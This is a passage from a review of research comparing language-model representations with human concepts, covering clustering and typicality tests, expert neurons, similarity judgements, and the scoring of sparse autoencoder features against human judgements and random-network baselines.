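The largest recent catalogues use only whether each activation is positive or negative and ignore its size. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, gave four language models every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies, one at a time. They recorded the signs of the resulting activations and found each token's neighbours, the tokens whose signs differed from its own in the fewest places. The neighbours of "France" include Paris, Rome, Spain and Germany. A clustering algorithm then used the places where the neighbours' signs disagreed to split them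 into smaller groups, such as cities and countries. The method kept a group if its members shared more signs than chance would predict. They built two catalogues for each model, one from its activations and one directly from the table of numbers it stores for its vocabulary. Each catalogue contains between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts.

These totals depend heavily on the rule for merging duplicates. The method merges two groups only if they share at least 90% of their combined distinct tokens. Two groups of 17 tokens that differ in a single member share 16 of 18, or 89%, so they count as two concepts. One catalogue for Mistral 7B lists 81,006 concepts, with a median of 17 members, from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. If 17 is also close to the average, each token belongs to about forty concepts on average. The reported overlap between concepts is close to zero, but it is an average over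 all pairs, and most pairs in so large a catalogue are unrelated.

Nalagatla and colleagues validated the catalogues without human labels. They built each concept's sign pattern from some of its members, then tested whether the pattern could distinguish the remaining members from random tokens, which it nearly always could. But the method had grouped those members because their signs were similar, so a high score is expected whether or not a person would see a connection between them.

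They also tested 175 categories chosen by people, such as animals and emotions, and could detect nearly all of them from the signs. This shows that the activations contain enough information to recover many human categories once someone supplies examples, but not that the groups the method finds by itself are the ones people would make.

Their comparison with untrained networks is more informative, and the BERT study did not make one. Starting from 200 tokens, the method found no concepts in randomly initialised versions of two models and one in a third, a meaningless group that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". The catalogues therefore depend on what the models learned in training. Researchers could find out how many of the groups people would recognise by mixing a random sample of the groups with random sets of tokens and having annotators independently write a label for each.

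## Human word categories and the embeddings of language models

The annotators of BERT's clusters could invent a category for whatever they noticed. A stricter test uses categories that psychologists recorded long before the models existed. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from three classic datasets, by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), and tests whether the embeddings of more than 40 language models fall into the same groups.

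### Birds, furniture and 1,049 items

Together the three data sets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The psychologists named each category and listed candidates, and participants rated how typical each one was rather than sorting the items into groups. A robin, for example, counts as a very typical bird and a penguin as a poor one. The experimenters therefore largely set the category boundaries, and the participants mainly graded the items within them. McCloskey and Glucksberg also found that people disagreed about whether moderately typical items belonged at all, and sometimes changed their own answers later, so a second group of people would not reproduce the categories perfectly either.

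Shani and colleagues took two kinds of word representation from each model. One is the static embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary and looks up before the first layer runs. The first version of the paper used only static embeddings, and critics objected that looking them up involves none of the network's computation. The revised version also put each word into a short sentence ("This is a robin.") and recorded the word's activations at every layer. In both cases, they averaged the vectors of words made of several tokens.

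They then ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories and compared the clusters with those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and scored higher than models with 70 billion parameters.

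K-means would score 0.55 on two equally large categories if it put about one item in ten into the wrong cluster. On ten categories, with errors scattered evenly, it would get the same score with nearly a quarter of the items in the wrong cluster. The models therefore recover the broad categories, but with many mistakes.

Several choices favour the models a little. Shani and colleagues gave k-means the number of categories to find, so the test doesn't show that the embeddings fall into that many groups on their own. They also picked the best layer using the same items they report the score on, and chose the sentence partly because it performed well. The random seed made almost no difference.

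A larger problem is that a table in the paper's appendix gives much lower scores for the static embeddings. BERT-large gets between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three data sets, and the Llama models mostly get less than 0.05, which is barely above chance. The same table lists negative values of normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so something in it is mislabelled or miscalculated. The table may be left over from an earlier version. Until someone reruns the analysis, the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores.

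Shani and colleagues also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian with Google Translate. Larger models did better in these languages, though not in English, probably because they had seen more non-English text. But the categories were still the American ones from the 1970s, and Spanish speakers may well group some of the items differently.

### What co-occurrence can explain

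The most revealing comparison is with two much simpler methods, word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single list of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. Word2vec trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. GloVe starts from a table that counts how often word j appears near word i, written Xᵢⱼ, and fits the embeddings so that

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ,

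where w and w̃ are the embeddings of a word and of a neighbour, and the b terms absorb how common each one is. Two words with similar neighbours end up with similar embeddings. "Robin" and "sparrow" may seldom appear together, but both appear near "nest" and "feathers".

According to Shani and colleagues, word2vec and GloVe rival the best layers of modern models at recovering the human categories. Neither method computes anything about a whole sentence, so counts of nearby words seem to be enough to recover most of what k-means finds in the larger models. Broad categories also appear to be among the easiest things to learn from text. In OLMo-7B, which has released checkpoints from throughout its training, agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45, some 80% of its final value, in the first tenth of training.

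This is good evidence that dataset statistics can produce the category boundaries, but people write similar things about objects they treat as similar, so co-occurrence may be how human categories get into a model. Word2vec and GloVe are also trained, so they aren't strictly null models. Clustering the raw co-occurrence counts would show how much training adds. Co-occurrence and human judgement should agree on birds and furniture, so to distinguish between the two, researchers need words that appear in similar contexts but belong to different categories, such as "nest" and "robin".

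### How typical is a penguin?

Typicality provides a finer test. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's ratings of how typical the item is of that category. For most language models, the correlation was below 0.2.

| Model | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
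|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, layer with the best clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, static | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2vec beat almost every language model. The text encoder of CLIP, the image-and-caption model, scored higher than word2vec on the smallest of the three data sets (0.53) but not on the other two. Word2vec may have done well because people write "bird" near "robin" more often than near "penguin". Another possible reason is that typical items tend to have common names, and a word's frequency affects its embedding. Controlling for word frequency would help distinguish these explanations.

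The table also shows that the layer at which BERT-large best separates the categories captures typicality poorly, and the same is true of most of the models. A plausible reason is that a layer that packs all the birds tightly together has less room to place robins nearer the centre than penguins. An analyst who chooses a layer for its clean clusters may therefore lose the differences in typicality that people notice.

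Word ambiguity and tokenization may also contribute to the low correlations. Static embeddings mix all the meanings of a word, and the items have 3.5 dictionary senses on average, though the median is two. Shani and colleagues reply that most of the items are fairly unambiguous, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain differences between models. It could still lower every model's score. Splitting words into tokens may lower scores too, because averaging the tokens' embeddings is a crude way to represent a word. BERT uses 1.65 tokens per item and Llama 2.19. But Gemma uses as few as BERT and still does worse, so tokenization can't be the full explanation.

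The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. The main text describes each item's similarity to the category's name, but the captions of the result tables describe its similarity to the centre of a cluster. These can differ, since the embedding of "bird" needn't lie at the centre of the embeddings of particular birds.

An average over all items may hide good performance on the clear cases. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested, in Italian, whether models assigned a higher probability to the more typical of two items. Models were more accurate when one item came to people's minds much more readily than the other. People probably also disagree most about the close cases.

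### The compression objective

Shani and colleagues draw their most striking conclusion from a third analysis. They argue that language models compress information aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more nuance. To measure this, they score any grouping C of a set of items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| σ_c²,

where the sum runs over the clusters, |C_c| is the number of items in cluster c, and σ_c² is their average squared distance from the cluster's centre. A lower score is better. The first term measures complexity, the information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is:

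I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|.

Identifying one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items form two clusters of four, someone who knows the cluster still needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the grouping carries 1 bit. A single cluster of eight carries 0 bits, and eight clusters of one item each carry all 3 bits.

The second term, distortion, measures how much detail is lost by replacing each item with the centre of its cluster. It is zero if every item has its own cluster and largest if all the items share one. The weight β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, determines how much distortion must fall to justify one more bit. In every model and on all three data sets, the k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories. Their average entropy, a second measure, was also lower.

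### Whose distances?

The second term uses distances between the model's own embeddings. The distortion equals the within-cluster sum of squares divided by the number of items, and k-means works by reducing that sum. The test therefore compares clusters chosen for low distortion in a model's space with categories that people formed without any access to that space, so the human categories could hardly have outperformed the clusters.

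The example of the whale, salmon, bat and robin shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a model gives habitat twice the weight of biological class, and that people do the opposite. As before, the model then pairs the whale with the salmon, and people pair it with the bat. Both groupings carry 1 bit. In the model's space, the model's clusters have a distortion of 0.25 and the human ones a distortion of 1, so with β = 1 they score 1.25 and 2. In the human space the scores swap, and the model's clusters look inefficient. Each grouping compresses equally well in its own space, so the difference in scores comes only from how the model and people weight habitat and class.

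The first term is also biased, because for a given number of clusters it is highest when they are all the same size. Two clusters of seven and one give only 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for two clusters of four. If the psychologists listed roughly as many birds as vehicles, the human categories are about as complex as they can be, but this reflects how the psychologists drew up the lists, not how people think. K-means can produce clusters of unequal size. Because both terms are biased in this way, even a network with random weights would probably seem to compress better than people, and this would be an easy control to run.

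Shani and colleagues call their metrics a proxy and one lens among many. They suggest that human categories look inefficient because they serve other goals, such as flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. They also found no correlation between a model's score and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20 across 13 models). None of this deals with the choice of space in which distortion is measured. A fairer comparison would also measure it in a space built from human judgements, such as the one fitted to the THINGS odd-one-out choices.

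Research on colour words comes closer to doing this, and supports the opposite conclusion about people. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treated a language's colour words as a way of compressing what people see. They found that colour naming across languages is close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Languages differ mainly in how much accuracy they give up for simplicity, so some have more precise vocabularies than others. People therefore compress their own perception very well. Colour may be a special case, since few domains have such a well-measured perceptual space, but the result makes it hard to argue that human categories are inefficient in general.

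Part of the contrast between people and models may still hold. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had language models learn made-up colour vocabularies from examples and pass them on through repeated rounds of learning. Vocabularies that started out random became more efficient, as they do when people do the same task. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of trade-offs found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple systems with little detail. This looks like a tendency to over-compress, and the result doesn't depend on k-means.

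### Expert neurons

Other ways of reading a model give much closer agreement with people. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that respond to a concept. For "cat", they had another language model write 400 sentences about cats, and added 1,000 sentences about other things. They then used average precision to measure how well each neuron separated the two sets. This score is 1 if every cat sentence activates the neuron more strongly than all the non-cat sentences, and about 0.29 if the neuron's activations rank the sentences in random order. Neurons that score above 0.5 count as "experts" on cats.

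The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share, divided by the number of experts on either one. If "cat" and "dog" have 300 experts each and share 200, their similarity is 200/400, or 0.5. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these values with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs from the MEN collection. The correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Agreement between people was 0.84. The cosine similarity of embeddings from the same models' final layer reached a correlation of only 0.25 with the human ratings.

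The expert neurons also formed hierarchies. Of the neurons that were expert on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also expert on "animal". The figure was about 8% when "animal" was paired with the members of a different category, and under 1% when it was paired with unrelated words. The published version, *ExpertLens* (2026), reports that the method matches the level of agreement between people and does better than sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features.

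The comparison between 0.25 and 0.79 changes several things at once, so it doesn't establish that neurons reveal a human notion of similarity that embeddings obscure. The experts come from hundreds of sentences and every layer, and their similarity is measured differently. The final layer is also an unpromising place to look for human categories. In a model that predicts the next word, the activations there for "cat" have to determine what comes after "cat", so they may group words by what tends to follow them. Taking embeddings from a middle layer, averaged over the same 400 sentences, would show which of the changes matters.

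The wording of the sentences may also explain part of the result. Descriptions of cats and dogs will share words such as "fur" and "pet", and a neuron that responds to "fur" could qualify as an expert on both animals. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the choice of model that wrote the sentences made little difference, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because any fluent writer would use those words. Counting the words that the two sets of sentences share would give a baseline. If the counts predicted the MEN ratings nearly as well, the result would be another case of co-occurrence.

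The method also starts from human concepts, since the researchers supplied the word "cat" and searched for neurons that matched it. As with the 175 human categories tested on the sign-based catalogues, success doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would find the same distinctions by itself. Fedzechkina and colleagues suspect the task is too easy, since even the smallest model did well early in its training.

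### Asking the model instead

Researchers can also ask a model about similarity in words instead of examining its activations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 object names from THINGS. They used prompts because nobody knows which part of each model to compare with people. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, shifted and scaled that space to fit the one derived from people's choices. The score is the share of the variation in the human space that the model's fitted space accounts for.

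Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models trained only to predict text. The dimensions of a model's internal layers also affected the match, but the total number of parameters had little influence once these were taken into account. Instruction training drew objects of the same category closer together.

Some of that advantage may only reflect an ability to answer the question. *Cat, Rat, Meow* compared models' activations with their answers to prompts on the same word triplets, where guessing matches the majority choice half the time and the average person matches it 82% of the time. The instruction-trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters matched the majority on 80% of triplets at its best layer, but on only 48% when prompted. OpenELM with 450 million parameters reached 82% in its activations and never gave a usable answer. The activations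 and answers agreed only in the largest models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A poor score on prompts is therefore weak evidence that a small model lacks human-like similarities.

Instruction training seems to change the activations too, at least in some models. It raised the best-layer score from 66% to 79% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 81% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. The layer where agreement peaked also varied between model families, so there is no standard layer to recommend.

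The triplet that gives the paper its title shows how the question affects the answer. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the activations of every model without instruction training. People went by association here, while the models' choice matched category and so would count as the human-like one on Shani and colleagues' test. Neither answer is wrong, because the question doesn't say which kind of similarity to judge. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) avoids this ambiguity in some of its tests by asking about one feature of one category at a time, for 52 such combinations.

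The models were also poor at predicting where people would disagree. If a model's distances fully captured human similarity, the two options should be almost equally far from the target whenever people are split. But the correlation between the gap in distance and the level of human agreement was below 0.4 in every model. A model's distances can therefore match the majority vote often and still be a rather poor guide to which comparisons people find close.

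### Changing what the model predicts

Two members of Shani's group later tested whether the training task is responsible for some of the mismatch. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word, even if another would have meant the same. In "this sticker can be placed here", the model gets no credit for "attached". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replaced the single target with a set of words that would fit the context, and used the loss

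−log Σ p(t),

where the sum runs over all the words in the set. If a model gives "placed", "attached" and "put" a probability of 0.15 each, the ordinary loss for "placed" is about 1.9 and the new loss is about 0.8. The model no longer has to favour one of them.

Zhang and colleagues gave nine models brief extra training with this loss. On nine tests that compare sentences, the models' similarity scores then matched human ratings better than after the same amount of ordinary training. Extra training with random words in place of the synonyms did worse, as did ordinary training on copies of the text with the synonyms substituted. The improvement grew with the weight given to the new loss. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's groupings depend on what its task requires, because the change in the task was small and the controls rule out the more obvious alternatives.

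However, the synonyms came from the models themselves. One version of the method kept words whose embeddings were already similar, and the other had the instruction-trained version of the same model choose them. The training may therefore strengthen a notion of similarity that the models already had. Larger models also tended to match people slightly less well than smaller ones, which may again be because Zhang and colleagues used only the last layer.

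### Consistent but not aligned

Stable results can make any of these readings look more trustworthy than it is. Shani and colleagues' scores hardly changed with the random seed, and about 80% of the expert neurons reappeared when Fedzechkina and colleagues drew new sentences. So the groupings aren't accidents of sampling, but a model can consistently make distinctions that people don't.

Huynh (2026) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *Consistency Without Alignment*. A model receives a hidden pair of objects and has to hint at it by choosing from a fixed list of descriptions. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" is the best description, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the game. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but applies to only 231 of them. Because the objects' properties come from human ratings, Huynh could calculate which option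 describes the pair best, which one helps a listener most, and how well choosing at random would do.

Huynh tested seven models with three scoring rules each. In all 21 combinations, the model's choices depended reliably on which pair it had to describe. But in eight of them, the choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones on the scale between the two strategies, and in five they described the pair worse than random choices would. How strongly a model responded to the pair correlated only weakly with how far its choices were from random (r = 0.30). Huynh has designed a version for people but hasn't collected the data yet, so it isn't known how close people come to either strategy.

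## Sparse autoencoder features as judged by people and by language models

An SAE can return from a few thousand to a million features for a single layer of a language model. People can't read through that many, so researchers usually have one language model describe each feature and another test the description. The resulting auto-interpretability score measures how well the description predicts where the feature fires. It is widely used as evidence for a broader claim, that SAE features are concepts a person would recognise.

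### From activating texts to a name

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* ran 50,000 64-token pieces of web text through a language model and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received five of the twenty pieces that activated a feature most and described when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then tried to predict the feature's activations in further pieces from that description alone.

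*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, a feature that fired on "round" or "circular" in fifteen texts about things such as a bowl, the craters of the Moon and a mosquito bite. A language model was asked to summarise what the marked words share in at most 30 words, and advised not to be "overly specific or overly broad". It described them as words for round or circular shapes.

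A second model, the judge, received this description with fifteen new texts and listed those in which it expected the feature to fire. Researchers call this detection. Five of the new texts describe something round, such as a watch bezel or a buried crater, and a sixth mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports series. If the feature fires on the word "round" in any sense, and so on all six, a judge that picks only the five about round things is right about 14 of the 15 texts, a score of 0.93. But a judge that always answered "none" would score 9/15, or 0.6. Some studies therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating texts. By this measure, the first judge scores ½(5/6 + 9/9), or 0.92, and the one that always answers "none" scores 0.5.

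In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge predicts each token's activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. If the actual activations for "two big round holes in" are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and the judge predicts 0, 5, 10, 5, 0, the correlation is 0.80.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation don't always give similar scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced detection and fuzzing, found a correlation of 0.73 between those two scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

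### Whose standard the score applies

None of these methods measures how people would group the texts. The feature's activations determine which answers count as correct, and the describing model determines how general the description is. The fifteen texts about round things would fit "the words round and circular", "curved shapes" or "geometric terms" equally well. Which description is chosen depends on what the model treats as too broad, and the judge probably interprets the description in much the same way, especially if the same model does both jobs, as in *Group-SAE* (2024). A high score therefore shows that one language model can describe a pattern in words that another can apply. Both were trained on text that people wrote, so people will usually understand the description, but they might have grouped the same texts differently.

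Paulo and Belrose (2025) raise two further objections in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The score depends on the quality of both the description and the feature, so a clear feature with a clumsy description gets a low score. Using the score also means assuming that whatever people can recognise will fit into a short description.

A feature's description also depends on which texts someone collected. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature whose 45 published examples mostly showed the English word "the". When the researchers fed the network its whole vocabulary, one token at a time, the feature responded to "inthe", "Nella" and "Nei". The most specific description that passed their tests was of Italian words for "in the", such as "nella".

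van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored features of two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When they only drew new examples from the same collection, it was about zero for simulation and no more than 0.18 for detection. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as chance would predict, even though the descriptions stayed similar. Rewording a description made little difference to detection or simulation, but a lot to fuzzing.

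Low reliability can partly reflect a narrow range of scores, since small errors easily reorder features that are about equally clear. Averages were steadier, with one model's mean detection scores staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, so an average over a whole dictionary is more reliable than the score of any one feature. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design explained at most 11% of the variation.

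A score also needs a baseline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. The activating texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the site doesn't store them, but the rule would still reach 0.88 if the marks on the non-activating texts were placed randomly.

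The language models may not have used this shortcut. In a smaller sample, they accepted nine or ten of eleven activating texts whose middle token had no mark. Chen also built a cleaner simulation test from natural text cut at random positions. One commercial model scored 0.33 on it with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so descriptions do carry information about features. But a high fuzzing score is weak evidence of this unless it is higher than the score such a rule would get, and even features of networks with random weights can score well.

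### Agreeing on a description

Several studies have compared the language-model judge with people. Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators at a university, with high-school-level English, to repeat the whole procedure on 30 features. For each feature, the annotators read the same fifteen activating texts as the model, wrote their own description, and predicted which of fifteen new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched those of the judge, GPT-5-mini. This is very close agreement, since chance alone would give 56% if about a third of the texts activate each feature, as in the example of round things.

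The scores based on people's predictions and those based on the model's correlated less well, at 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because features of these SAEs scored about 0.92 on average, which left little variation to correlate, and one different answer out of fifteen changes a feature's score by 0.07.

The close agreement shows that people and the model predict that the feature will fire on the same texts. It is much weaker evidence that they divide meanings in the same way, because most of the texts are easy to judge. In the example, nine of the fifteen have nothing to do with shapes or the word "round". Annotators who had written "curved shapes" and "geometric terms" would have given the same fifteen answers, and someone who had written "the word round" might have differed from them only on the "eleventh round". Testing whether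 people draw the boundary in the same place would require texts about ovals, spheres and squares.

Liu and colleagues did use near misses of this kind. A language model used each description to write texts that should activate the feature and closely related texts that should not. Across 250 features, the first descriptions correctly excluded 80% of the near misses. An automated agent then revised the descriptions for up to ten rounds, which raised the figure to 93%. One of its standard repairs was to add explicit exceptions. The feature stays the same, so a better score may come from a description that no longer matches any category people would use.

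People also agree closely when they are given the description. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model described how amplifying a feature changed a network's writing, and two people judged whether each of 191 texts showed the effect the model described. They agreed on 93% of the texts (kappa 0.85). The question was narrow, and neither person had to decide what the effect was.

Agreement was much weaker in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where the judges decided which features were valid at all. Of 723 candidates, a language model kept 286 and a panel of three psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The model kept about three quarters of the features that the panel accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features it kept. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.31.

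Liu and colleagues ask both kinds of question in one study. Their agent describes the texts that activate a feature, the words that become more likely when the feature is amplified, and the connection between the two. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers. For 37 of the 40 features (92.5%, kappa 0.826), they agreed on whether the proposed connection was plausible enough to pass. They also chose one of three labels for the connection: the two meanings are equivalent, one shifts to the other in an understandable way, or there is a break between them. They agreed on the label for only 28 features (70%, kappa 0.576).

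Two people who use three labels at the same rates will agree at least a third of the time by chance. The reported kappa implies a chance rate of only 29%, so the two researchers must have used the labels at different rates. They probably disagreed about the boundaries between labels as well as about individual features. In the published examples, a feature that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as equivalent, while one that fires on legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes" counts as a shift. Both researchers could find each connection plausible and still disagree about whether the meaning had changed.

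Paulo and Belrose used an intruder test, which needs no description of the feature. Each question showed four texts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, with some tokens highlighted. They took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy per feature correlated at 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's, and the correlation between two people was 0.87 on 40 features, though with only three to five questions per feature. People and language models thus find much the same features coherent. However, the intruders came from texts that activate other features, so many were probably about something quite different from the other four texts.

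### Texts that a feature misses

All these tests select some texts because they activate the feature, and most choose the others at random, so they seldom include a text that fits the description but fails to activate the feature. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a round object, and a feature described as "round objects" activates on only half of those. Ten random texts would include one that the feature misses in about one test out of 200, so the feature would score almost as well as one that activates on every text mentioning a round object.

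Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these misses directly. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. For each feature, they took fifteen activating texts from a sample of two million tokens and cut each to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that kept whatever the fifteen had in common and varied only what already varied among them. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of new texts that activate it.

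The prompt for GPT-4.1-mini did not include a description of the feature. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to the descriptions being too general. This is further evidence that the usual descriptions are broader than the features.

The main test used an SAE with a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had enough activating texts and still fired on at least 90% of them after shortening. Most of these were highly sensitive. But among the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of 0.9 or more, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Across all the features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

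Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activate a feature, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They rated 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it "indistinguishable", and all 16 texts written for other features unrelated or weakly related.

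So people often see no difference between texts that a feature separates. This is more direct evidence about human grouping than an auto-interpretability score, because people judged texts that the feature leaves out. But Tian and colleagues annotated the texts themselves, and with so few texts the true gap between 79% and 83% could be as large as twenty points. Some failures may also come from short openings. In about 30% of the new texts, at most five tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature, and failures were more common in those texts.

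Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Adjusting for how often features fire did not change the pattern. The filters excluded 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the comparison covers a smaller and probably simpler share of features as dictionaries grow. Tian and colleagues report the same decline for seven types of SAE with 4,000 to 65,000 features. But their appendix gives averages of about 0.98 after filtering at each of these sizes, so unless the table is wrong, any decline is slight.

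All the large dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network. If dictionary size changes which texts a feature misses, some of the misses are artefacts of the method rather than distinctions the network makes. One likely cause is that large dictionaries split general concepts into narrower ones and leave gaps in the general feature.

### Interpretability and usefulness

Researchers also use features to steer a model, by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the features that make sense to a judge are also the ones the network uses, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should work better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated how well the steered text expressed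 the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

They compared the SAEs in pairs and calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the interpretability and steering scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, and was no longer reliably positive among the least sparse.

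Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised average steering scores from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between interpretability and this improvement was about −0.07, from which they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. This conclusion is too strong, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score. That measure favours SAEs that started low, and the more interpretable ones tended to start higher. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, despite the near-zero correlation. The relevant comparison would be between interpretability and the final steering scores.

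The names may also explain part of the weak link. A feature's name comes from the texts that activate it, while steering depends on the words it promotes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the texts and the promoted words differed in meaning for 70.7% of 215 features, though the disagreement over labels makes that figure uncertain. One feature activates on texts about tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". A judge looking for tourism might give text steered with this feature a low score even if the feature had a strong and consistent effect. Rating the same text against a description of the promoted words would show how much of the weak link comes from the names.

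## Sparse autoencoders compared with random networks and repeated runs

A description can accurately predict a feature's activations even if the network never learned the distinction it describes. Researchers can check for this with two kinds of null model. If features from a network with random weights score as well as those from a trained one, a high score may be too easy to get, or the features may follow regularities of the text. If features score as well when part of the SAE is random, the result probably comes more from the method than from what the SAE learned. Retraining the SAE with a new random seed also tests the method.

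### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the ordinary trained model, and the second was the same model before any training. For the third and fourth, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, keeping the trained static embeddings in the third but randomizing them in the fourth. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but used a new random embedding for each token every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "circular" had unrelated embeddings.

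For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the descriptions, which is called the fuzzing task. Heap and colleagues scored the answers by the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, as in an earlier study of single-layer transformers. Chess-playing transformers also show a clear gap between trained and random weights.

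Chen's shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked probably doesn't explain the result, because it would have raised the control's score too. In the random networks, unlike in the control, each token always starts from the same numbers. Even random weights then turn "circular" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can assign a feature to it, and "the word circular" accurately describes that feature. The score is therefore accurate for the feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned it.

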